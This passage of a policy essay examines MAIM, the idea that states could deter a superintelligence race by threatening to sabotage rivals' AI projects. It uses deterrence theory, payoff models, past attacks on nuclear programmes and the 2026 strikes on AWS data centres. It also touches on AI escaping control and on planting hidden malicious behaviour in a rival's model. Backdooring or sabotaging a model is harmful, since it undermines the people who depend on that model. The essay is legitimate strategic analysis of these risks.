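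Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose 2023 book Fearon draws on, goes further and argues that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be impossible for any computer, because the calculation grows too quickly as the defender adds decoys. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he was not sure he would go that far, and Fearon's argument does not depend on Geist's claim.

Fearon concedes that he is "not sure what could be done" if AI could quickly brainwash or blackmail the officers and leaders who control the weapons. He treats highly effective mind control as fanciful and adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world. That is probably true, but it doesn't help his case against MAIM, because a government that expected a rival to gain this power would have strong reason to sabotage the rival's project.

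### Would the defender have time?

Most of Fearon's countermeasures take months or years to put in place. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then quickly build the means for a disarming strike, while its rivals struggled to build countermeasures in time. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* makes a similar case, but holds that a decisive advantage would require the leader to disarm all other nuclear states at once without suffering unacceptable damage. For the United States, that means disarming Russia as well as China.

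Cheap manufacturing would help most with finding submarines and with missile defence, where part of the obstacle is the number of sensors and interceptors needed. But rivals would see these being built and could start to respond. Winter-Levy worries more about improvements in software. If an AI system suddenly became much better at analysing images and signals that the United States already collects, nothing visible would change, and China might not know that its launchers were exposed. Sudden vulnerability therefore seems most likely for mobile launchers and command networks, and least likely for submarines. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a large technological lead would probably make a disarming strike possible, but that its success would not be certain enough to justify launching one unprovoked.

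AI could also help the defender hide. The Modern War Institute describes underwater drones that imitate the behaviour of a missile submarine, and AI systems that splice false images into an enemy's satellite feed. It expects any lead in this contest between hiding and finding to be short-lived and hard to judge at the time.

Experts also disagree about how many weapons must survive a strike to preserve deterrence. Most academics think destroying 90 per cent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be pointless, since the rest could still devastate the United States. American policy, however, has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, found this persuasive and suggested that a country able to destroy 295 of 300 weapons would face a different decision from one that expected all 300 to arrive.

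This matters even if nobody launches the strike. Fearon compares conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, which goes to the side willing to accept more risk. A leader who expected to lose five cities instead of 300 could accept more risk, and so might prevail in a crisis over Taiwan without being able to disarm China. AI could therefore weaken nuclear deterrence without ending it. Rivals would have reason to worry, but not everything would be at stake, as the proposal assumes it would be.

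### Sudden or gradual advantage

Hendrycks and his allies answer that the leader's advantage would not depend on any particular weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it matters more that a state with far better AI could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond. They were replying to *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, in which Wildeford and Oscar Delaney accept only for the sake of argument that AI would lead to world domination if nobody resisted. The paper also points out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn those months into an overwhelming lead. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

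Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, instead expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. Discoveries need checking and factories need building, so many advantages would take years to have practical effects. Some subjects, such as strategic decision-making, may be too unpredictable for extra intelligence to bring proportionate improvement. If so, there would be no single moment when one state could impose its will on the rest.

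Both sides could be right, because Hendrycks and Khoja mainly discuss research and Mazarr mainly discusses what research leads to. A recursion might produce superintelligence within a year, but its owner might still need several more years to fill the ocean with sensors, and rivals could use that time to protect their arsenals. The main exception to this delay is software, above all cyberattacks. Fearon thinks a cyberattack's effects on command systems would be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical strike or overthrow the government. If he is right, even a very fast recursion would not disarm a nuclear power by itself.

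Neither side can settle with evidence whether superintelligence would end nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja rely partly on statements by the heads of AI companies, who benefit from high expectations. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states cannot base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong, but the same caution applies to relying on a strike that nobody has tested.

### What leaders believe

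Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends less on AI's actual progress than on what decision-makers believe about it. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to disarm it may attack. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, gives a similar warning in his own chapter. A false alarm could therefore be dangerous even if Fearon is right about submarines and decoys.

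*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how such a fear could spread. If AI seems to make arsenals easier to find, every nuclear power has to assume its own is at greater risk. Each then moves closer to hair-trigger alert and takes ambiguous warnings more seriously, the spiral that Schelling described. Measures to protect arsenals carry risks too. Winter-Levy points out that launchers driven faster have more accidents, and that a government worried about its communications may let junior officers decide when to fire. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

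Doubt about its own AI can also restrain the leading state. Lalwani asked whether an American president would believe an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Fearon thinks a planned disarming strike is unlikely for this reason, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

So far, neither government has shown much sign of expecting to be disarmed. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition. He accepts that this would change if a single, obvious threshold appeared. Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell the military power of AGI to an insecure rival. MAIM is hard to reconcile with this advice, because its threat of sabotage is credible only if governments believe that superintelligence could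 end nuclear deterrence. By spreading that belief, its supporters risk creating the fear they want to manage.

### What remains of the reason for sabotage

If nuclear retaliation survives, a state that falls behind in AI still has a good deal of protection. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, according to Winter-Levy, and still cannot make it give up what it cares about most. Fearon accepts that an early lead in AI could decide a conventional fight over less vital territory, and it could help China in an attack on Taiwan. Those losses would be serious but not total. A government that feared for its deterrent could also improve its own decoys, submarines and codes, which is much less likely to start a war than bombing a rival's data centre. Fearon concludes that states have less reason to take extreme measures to stop a rival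 from getting AGI first.

Fearon's argument deals with only half of the danger behind the proposal, since a surviving submarine can't stop a state from losing control of the system it builds. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. Hendrycks and Khoja think that even allies would be gravely concerned about a project that risked a loss of control, though they wouldn't expect the country running it to attack them. For those who share this fear, the case for sabotage doesn't depend on whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear arsenal.

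## Is a threat to strike first as stable as a threat to strike back?

Even if a government has good reason to sabotage a rival's AI project, its threat to do so may not deter the rival from starting one. Under MAD, each side threatens to attack only after the other has attacked, whereas under MAIM each side threatens to attack in peacetime, once it judges the other's project too close to success. Mazarr objects that this "inverts the true logic" of MAD, because it turns the first strike, which MAD ruled out, into a standing policy.

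He had raised the problem earlier with two RAND colleagues, days after the proposal appeared. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) expected each government to watch the other's AI projects almost to the point of paranoia, because it would be hard to tell when the dangerous moment had come, and they warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

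### Why waiting becomes dangerous

A president whose submarines are safe at sea can wait to find out whether a warning of incoming missiles is false, because the submarines could still retaliate the next day. A threat of sabotage, however, can be carried out only for a limited time. Mazarr and his colleagues point out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then prevent the attack. Since the rivals have to act before that happens and won't know the date, they have reason to act early.

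The racing state is short of time too. Suppose its rivals have a 5 per cent chance of disabling the project each month. A two-year project then has a 29 per cent chance of finishing, while a six-month one has a 74 per cent chance. The threat may discourage a state from starting, but once a state has started, the threat gives it a reason to hurry and skip safety tests.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result in a model without sabotage. Reliable monitoring reduces the pressure to race while both sides are far from the finish, because each can see that it has time for safety work. But when one side gets close, the other may deploy an unsafe system of its own to avoid losing.

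Mazarr draws the contrast a little too sharply, since, as he grants, both superpowers explored first-strike weapons. But strategists of Schelling's school thought those weapons threatened stability, whereas MAIM relies on their equivalent to create stability.

### What a racing state stands to lose

Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state, losing its project to sabotage is worth −10, and never starting is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that rivals disable the project, racing is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 100 − 110*p* on average. This stays above zero until *p* reaches about 91 per cent, so racing would still be worthwhile for a state that expected sabotage to succeed nine times out of ten.

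If the penalty is nuclear retaliation, costing 1,000, the value of the gamble becomes 100 − 1,100*p*, and a chance of just over 9 per cent is enough to deter. MAD could therefore work despite a lot of doubt about whether the other side would retaliate, but MAIM can work only if there is very little doubt that sabotage would succeed, unless the threat includes something worse than the loss of the project.

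*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, includes this problem in its list of seven conditions for deterrence, one of which is that the threat must outweigh what the rival stands to gain. Mueller argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that deterrence by denial works only if a failed attempt is expensive, because otherwise there is little reason not to try. He had attacks on AI projects in mind, but the same applies to the projects themselves. Companies would build most of the data centres anyway to serve their customers, so the extra cost of a failed bid for dominance might be small. If that cost were 1 instead of 10, sabotage would have to succeed 99 per cent of the time.

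The other doubtful number is the 0 for never starting. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that stops its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, since the programme is gone either way. If stopping also means losing 10, racing is better unless sabotage is certain. If holding back lets the rival win, and that means losing 50, even certain sabotage does not deter, because it means losing only 10.

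| Cost to the racer if its rivals respond | Value of not racing | Chance of a response needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the project) | 0 | 91% |
| 1,000 (nuclear retaliation) | 0 | 9% |
| 10 | −10 (stopping loses the project too) | 100% |
| 10 | −50 (the rival wins) | No chance is high enough |
| 10 | 40 (slower research that rivals accept) | 55% |

The fourth row assumes that a state whose project fails loses only the project. If the rival then wins, the failed racer loses 60 and the threshold is about 94 per cent, which is hardly better. The result could change because both states can make the threat, and a state that trusts its ability to sabotage the rival does not expect to lose by holding back.

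A state might lose much less by stopping than by being sabotaged, contrary to the claim that it would lose as much either way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to deter intelligence recursion, which a state could give up while keeping its data centres, customers and ordinary research. A missile strike might destroy all of these. But they also recommend separating dangerous projects from ordinary services so that attacks hit only the former, and the better this works, the less a racing state has to fear from an attack.

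### When a rival would attack

The simplest rule for a government considering sabotage is to attack when the probability that a rival's project will bring it dominance, multiplied by the loss that would follow, exceeds the expected loss from attacking. Suppose the rival's dominance would mean a loss of 500, and an attack carries a 5 per cent chance of a war that would mean a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from attacking is 50, so the government should attack once it thinks the project has more than a 10 per cent chance of bringing dominance. If attacks work only half the time, the threshold doubles to 20 per cent. A government that attacks at 10 per cent should expect nine out of ten of its attacks to hit projects that would never have brought dominance.

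The rule leads to a different result for a nuclear first strike. Retaliation would almost certainly inflict a loss of 1,000 on the attacker, more than the 500 it fears losing, so it should hold back even if it is sure of the danger. Secure second-strike forces therefore restrain frightened governments as well as calm ones. MAIM, by contrast, works only if governments find an attack worthwhile when they are frightened enough, since otherwise the threat is not credible.

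The racing state's own nuclear weapons complicate this, because they can deter rivals from attacking its AI project before it succeeds. In the example above, a government that is only half sure of the danger should not attack if it sees a 25 per cent chance of nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that the United States could build on this by committing in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack, though they call that strategy risky. That commitment would use a threat to strike back to protect a bid for dominance.

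A milder threat, such as sabotaging the attacker's own AI projects in return, probably wouldn't work. Mueller expects a state that is losing the race to accept such an exchange gladly, because its own projects are less valuable than the ones it would destroy.

How much China would expect to lose if the United States won is also uncertain. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the case for a Chinese attack into a chain of premises. The first is that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. The paper adds that China would be unlikely to lose this much if its own AI stayed nearly as good as America's. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans get there first, believing that China would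 be better at using the technology. It might then spy on American projects instead of attacking them.

### Shifting power and broken promises

War destroys lives and wealth, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave several reasons why they might not reach one. One is what he called a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its strength later, so a rival might start a war now that it would rather avoid.

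Suppose two states share something that yields 10 a year for ten years. A war would cost each side 10 and give the winner the whole yield of 100, and each state has an even chance of winning. Fighting now is worth 40 to each state, and an equal split is worth 50, so both prefer the split.

Suppose that from next year one of them will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. The weaker state would then lose more than it gained by fighting, so the stronger one could demand everything. The most the weaker state can get from peace is this year's whole yield of 10, so it does better to fight now for 40. The stronger state would be willing to promise an equal split for all ten years, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had grown stronger.

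If war cost each side 50 instead of 10, fighting now would be worth nothing, and the weaker state would accept its decline. Nuclear weapons have this effect as long as retaliation remains possible. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger comes from shifts in power that are large and fast compared with what a war would waste. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate the other one gradually.

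An intelligence recursion that produced superintelligence in a year would be about as fast a shift in power as one could imagine, while states can bargain over a gradual shift like the one Mazarr expects. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the same commitment problem when they write that American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

In Fearon's example of preventive war, the shift in power happens without either state choosing it, but a state decides whether to build an AI project. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modelled this kind of choice in *Known Unknowns* (2014), where a state can invest in weapons that would change the balance of power. If its rivals can see the investment, their threat of preventive war is enough to stop it without a war. This is probably the best theoretical support for MAIM, though the paper is not about AI.

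If rivals cannot see a state's investment in a weapon, the state may try to finish the weapon before they can respond, and they may attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch it against countries that are not arming. Their example was the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. MAIM therefore depends heavily on how much each side can see of the other's projects.

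History offers some support for the fear of desperate attacks. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 despite poor prospects because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race would feel the same. But such wars are rare. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged the probability of a preventive war over AGI to be low. They thought a state was more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In MAIM, the attacker is usually the state that is behind, but a state that already had AGI might attack its pursuers while it was still ahead.

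### Does the standoff settle anywhere?

Some critics say that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own. They argue that one side will want to race for the prize, the other will then want to attack, and neither will settle on a choice. A small example shows that this objection is partly right. State A either races or holds back, and state B either attacks A's project or does nothing. An attack always works, but B loses 20 by attacking, including the risk of war. If A wins, B loses 50. The table lists A's result first.

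| | B attacks | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | −10, −20 | 100, −50 |
| **A holds back** | −10, −20 | 0, 0 |

If B has to decide without seeing what A is doing, A may as well race. Racing gains A 100 if B does nothing, and if B attacks, A loses 10 whether it raced or not. B expects A to race and attacks. That outcome is an equilibrium, but the threat was meant to prevent it. If B can see A's choice first, it attacks only when A races. A then gets 0 by holding back and −10 by racing, so it holds back and B leaves it alone. In this version, MAIM works as intended and the equilibrium is stable.

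The problem returns when attacks can fail. B loses 20 by attacking but may avoid a loss of 50, so it will attack a racing project if the chance of success is above 40 per cent. But A holds back only if that chance is above 91 per cent. Between those two thresholds, A races and B attacks, even though both can see everything. Raising the loss that B fears widens this range, because B will then attack at a lower chance of success while A's threshold stays the same. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which suggests mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, sets a similar condition, that each side must have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage.

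Game theory gives some reason to fear a bad equilibrium, though it does not support the charge that there is none. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models a single encounter between the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding the option of preemptive strikes makes the game less stable. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse and loss of control.

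### How far the replies succeed

Hendrycks and Khoja first reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. Wildeford and Delaney had objected that a state might not know who had attacked it, and that its means of retaliation might not survive. Neither problem matters much if the aim is to stop a project before it succeeds. An attack can ruin a training run even if nobody can prove who did it, and secrecy helps the attacker by making retaliation less likely.

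The reply answers those two objections but doesn't fix the weakness in the payoffs, and in a way confirms it. If the threat involves no punishment, the racer risks only its project, so sabotage has to succeed almost every time to deter it. The reply also leaves Mazarr's complaint unanswered, since a state that acts before the danger arrives has to guess when it will arrive.

Hendrycks and Khoja call maiming attacks preemptive, but most would be preventive, because the danger would usually lie months or years ahead. Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be legal, while a preventive one usually isn't. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is itself the aggression, and that norms will change as governments grasp this. They note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

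Their precedent is the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. That campaign was one-sided, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In February 2026, five months after their essay appeared, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, so the case is hard to cite as an example of stability.

Their second reply is that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Preventive-war theory supports this, since a sudden shift in power frightens the state that is falling behind, whatever doctrine anyone has announced. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* makes the same point about a side that believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is losing. Rehman and colleagues were therefore wrong if they meant that MAIM would create the fear.

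But Hendrycks and Khoja go too far when they say that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate. In the earlier example, the weaker state accepted its decline once war became damaging enough, and Burdette and Demelash think war would be unlikely. A public doctrine of sabotage could also give each side a new reason to hide its projects, and hidden projects are the ones that provoke attacks on suspicion. The inspections that the proposal recommends would counter this, if states accepted them.

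The third reply is the most successful. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a state that races despite every threat. Its rivals begin with mild interference and make clear that worse will follow if it starts an intelligence recursion. Even if the race continues, the racer has to spend money on protecting its project that it could have spent on research, and it has a reason to choose less dangerous methods. If it refuses to talk, its rivals learn something about its intentions.

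The last row of the first table shows why this helps. If slower research is worth 40 and rivals leave it alone, a 55 per cent chance of losing a recursion is enough to make the slower path better. It is much easier to believe that sabotage would work a little more than half the time than nine times out of ten. *Against racing to AGI* likewise expects mutual deterrence to slow both sides down, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that the threat alone might lead states to regulate themselves.

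Sabotage can also impose a cost on only the state that deploys first, which a shared catastrophe does not. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a state that holds back suffers just as much if its rival's AI escapes control. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a project costs 10, a catastrophe costs each side 1,000, and either side's AI has an even chance of being safe. The state that deploys first expects −460, and the state that lets its rival go first expects −500. Deploying first is better by 40 however bad the catastrophe is, because the state's expected loss from it is the same either way. Any expected cost above 40 that fell only on the first state would make it wait.

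The paper's own example of such a cost is a large deposit that a developer would forfeit by deploying without a safety certificate. Losing a project to sabotage would be another. But the paper warns that a state may accept even a heavy cost if it expects the loser to be dominated completely.

Threats that only shape the race do not deal with a racer that protects its project well enough to withstand the milder attacks. *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if it depended on missiles alone. Hendrycks and Khoja say that other states could then justifiably consider "sober next steps", but do not say what these would be. Once covert sabotage has failed, the obvious next step is an open attack on the territory of a nuclear power.

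## Could an attack stop an AI project, or only delay it?

Nobody can estimate what an attack would do to an AI project as well as McNamara's staff could estimate what a hundred warheads would do to Soviet industry. Physicists knew how nuclear explosions behave, but no government is known to have tried to stop an AI project. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes and from the Iranian drones that hit Amazon's data centres in March 2026.

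### Why AI projects look fragile

Hendrycks and colleagues think a determined state could sabotage an AI project fairly easily. One reason is that training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that data centres on this scale are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily. They also call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax", so a well-resourced intelligence service could learn much of what the companies know. A spy who can read a company's systems may also be able to alter them.

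The supply of new chips is another weak point. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips outside China, and one Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print their finest layers. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block this supply for months or years. This would do little to slow a project that already had its chips and was a few months from its goal. It would also hurt the United States more than China, because American companies depend on Taiwan, while US export controls have already pushed Chinese companies towards chips made at home.

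Sabotage could also work without bombs, by creating doubt. IAPS suggests that China might plant hidden malicious behaviour in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. A bid for dominance depends on using the model militarily, and commanders might not dare to use one they suspected China had sabotaged. The developer would find it hard to prove that the model was safe to use.

### Saved copies and surviving chips

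MIRI objects that most sabotage would do little more than delay a project. Developers watch a training run closely and save copies of the model along the way, so after an interruption they can resume from the last sound copy. If an attack halts a 90-day run on day 60 and the newest copy is a day old, the developer loses one day of training, plus the time needed for repairs. If the attacker has been secretly corrupting the run since day 10, a developer that notices only on day 60 loses 50 days. MIRI expects developers to notice such corruption well before a run ends.

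Destroying the chips would set the project back further. Wildeford and Delaney point out that companies can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere, so the delay depends on how much computing power the project has left. Suppose the remaining work would take *T* months with all the project's compute, and progress is proportional to compute. If an attack destroys a share *f* of that compute, the work takes *T* / (1 − *f*) months, a delay of *Tf* / (1 − *f*) months.

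| Share of compute destroyed | Delay to a project with 12 months of work left |
|---|---|
| 11% | 1.5 months |
| 50% | 12 months |
| 75% | 36 months |
| 90% | 108 months |

The larger delays are unrealistic because the owner would replace the lost chips in far less than nine years. Developers also use much of their compute to serve customers, and they could switch it to research after an attack. A project might therefore lose a good part of its hardware and hardly slow down.

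An attack on an AI project is easier than a nuclear first strike because it can be quite imperfect and still be worth making. Destroying 90 per cent of a rival's warheads would probably not be enough, but destroying 90 per cent of its compute would nearly stop the project, at least until the rival rebuilt, because the remaining tenth does only about a tenth of the work.

### How many targets there are

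Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could manage even an imperfect attack. He argues that neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. IAPS replies that compute is currently very centralised, and so relatively easy to sabotage or destroy.

The figures give some support to each view. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues studied 500 large AI computing systems and found about 75 per cent of their combined performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The largest, in Memphis, had 200,000 chips. In late 2025 the research institute Epoch AI expected five American data centres, for Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, to reach a gigawatt of power during 2026, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. An attacker who wanted only to halt the biggest training runs would have a short list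 of targets. The attacker would need to hit the hundreds of targets Mazarr describes if those had to include the ordinary data centres to which a developer could move its work.

The longer list is growing quickly. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Amazon alone plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure, and about $18 billion in Louisiana this year. Training methods also matter. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the potential for sabotage as high while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change. If developers learned to train a leading model across many small sites, the short list would no longer be useful.

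An equal exchange of attacks would also do more harm to the country with less compute. Suppose each side destroys chips equal to 10 percentage points of the shares that Pilz and colleagues found. The United States would fall from 75 to 65 and keep 87 per cent of its compute, while China would fall from 15 to 5 and keep a third. The American advantage would grow from 5:1 to 13:1. On these numbers, the side losing the race would fall further behind, although Mueller expected it to welcome such an exchange. It would gain ground only if its attacks did much more damage than the ones it suffered.

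### What Iranian drones did to Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones attacked data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Fortune (2026) reported that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another damaged a third, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes this as possibly the first time anyone had targeted data centres in a war. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military.

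The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. AWS divides each of its regions into separate "availability zones" so that if one fails, the others can take over. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the attack disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once, which standard recovery plans did not allow for. Banking, payment and food delivery services went down.

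Repairs were slow. On 30 April AWS said that neither region could yet support customers' applications, and Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly half a year. In mid-September AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of the Emirati zones. Haranas writes that the Bahrain region was effectively offline by then. But most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

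A small number of drones closed some of these buildings for more than six months, which makes Wildeford and Delaney's point about rebuilding less reassuring for a developer in a hurry. But the customers' work moved elsewhere much faster than the buildings could be repaired, which supports Wildeford and Delaney's point about moving.

A company training a leading model would be between these cases. It could keep copies of its model in several places, as the careful customers did with their data, but it would need far more computing power than a bank or a delivery firm. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. A developer that lost its main training site would probably have to take chips away from its own customers, or ask its government to take them from other companies. A government that believed it was in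 a race for dominance might well agree.

The attack is also weak evidence because Iran was not trying to stop an AI project, and the sites were within easy reach of its drones, unlike a data centre in Tennessee. The Emirates have since begun to consider underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, despite the difficulties Hendrycks and Khoja describe.

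### What happened to sabotaged nuclear programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja's precedent, American action against Iran's nuclear programme, is in several ways closer to MAIM than MAD is. The attacker acts before the rival has the weapon and hopes to delay the programme. The target can rebuild, so the attacker may have to return. There is also a record of results, which nuclear deterrence lacks because no nuclear power has had to carry out its threat of all-out retaliation.

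Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, made uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines, which agrees with MIRI's figure of 11 per cent. MIRI argues that a similar attack on AI chips would also reach only some of them, because the chips differ in make and ownership, and operators who noticed the damage could turn off the power.

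By the formula above, losing 11 per cent of the machines should have delayed a year's work by about six weeks. Yet David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years. Sceptics thought this far too high, because Iran's output of enriched uranium had recovered. Iran's engineers spent months not knowing why centrifuges were failing, and if the officials were even partly right, that confusion may have delayed Iran more than the broken machines did. Secret sabotage of a training run might similarly delay a developer that could not find the fault.

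Open attacks have had mixed results. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had started operating. Israel long presented the raid as the reason Iraq had no bomb, but *Revisiting Osirak* (Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq's nuclear work had been drifting, with no firm decision to build a weapon, until the raid led Saddam Hussein to order a secret weapons programme based on enriching uranium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000, though former colleagues dispute much of his testimony. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a large enrichment effort that Western intelligence had mostly missed.

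Defenders of Israel's raid can answer that Iraq still had no bomb almost ten years later. But only the war that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait ended the secret programme, and Israel could not have counted on that.

Israel had more success in Syria. In September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a reactor that, according to American intelligence, Syria was building with North Korean help. Syria had one site and depended on a foreign supplier, so it could not easily start again, and it never rebuilt the reactor. The United States and China each have many data centres, a great deal of money and their own engineers, which makes them more like Iraq after 1981 than like Syria.

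The strikes on Iran in June 2025 show how hard it is to measure a delay even after an open attack. American bombers and missiles hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan, and President Trump said they had "obliterated" the sites. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. In early July a Pentagon spokesman estimated it at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

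These official estimates differ by a factor of up to eight, if "a few months" means three, even though everybody knew where the three sites were. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, before anyone could find out which estimate was right. An attacker that cannot tell whether it has delayed a project by three months or two years may well attack again to be safe.

Governments would probably find damage to an AI project harder to assess than damage to a nuclear program. Satellites can show a collapsed roof, but not whether the developer kept a copy of its model in another state. After the attacks on Iraq and Iran, scientists still knew how to build what the bombs had destroyed. AI researchers would also keep their knowledge and, if they had backups, most of the finished product.

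### What a delay is worth

Hendrycks and Khoja ask only that sabotage buy a few years, but even that would take repeated successful attacks. Suppose a project would take two years undisturbed, and each successful attack sets it back by six months. It would then take six successful attacks to keep the project from finishing for five years. The developer would learn something about its weaknesses from each one, and a cyberattack that works once may not work again, because the developer can study it and repair the flaw.

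In a race, how much a delay matters depends on the size of the rival's lead. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States. With a gap that size, a six-month delay to American work would erase the lead, even though the same delay to Iran's nuclear programme would count as a disappointment.

IAPS therefore treats a delay of six months or more as the test of whether MAIM works. It gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, IAPS gives a 60 per cent chance that it would launch attacks causing a delay of that length, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's judgements, and the second figure covers both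 whether China would attack and whether the attack would succeed, so it does not show how well sabotage would work.

Short delays would matter even more during an intelligence recursion, when a lead of months could become overwhelming. If capabilities double every two months, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI eight times as capable as its rival's, and a three-month delay cuts that to just under three times. If capabilities double every month, the same delay cuts the advantage from 64 times to eight. Faster growth makes each month of delay more valuable to the attacker, but it also makes attacking a month too late more dangerous.

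A defender of the proposal, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, counted the theft of model weights as a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between rivals. Theft may be better than bombing for a government that fears being dominated, since the government gains a model and destroys nothing. But theft is worse than no attack for anyone who mainly fears losing control of AI, because two states would then have the dangerous system instead of one.

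An attack that delays the leader by more than its lead could provoke an attack in return. If China is six months behind the United States and sets it back by nine, China leads by three months, and the United States then has the same reason to attack that China had. IAPS expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American projects while racing ahead with its own, and thinks China might accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. Without such a bargain, the two might keep sabotaging each other. MIRI reports that this often happened in tabletop exercises, where both sides slowed down but neither stopped, though it notes that the sample is small.

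Delay also deters some racers much better than others. The payoff example in the previous section assumed that a successful attack ended the bid, and even then sabotage had to succeed about nine times out of ten. A state with a six-month lead could lose everything it was racing for after a single six-month delay, but a state with a two-year lead would still finish first. MAIM is therefore weakest against a rival that is far ahead, the one other states would have most reason to fear.

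## Can each side see how far the other's AI projects have got?

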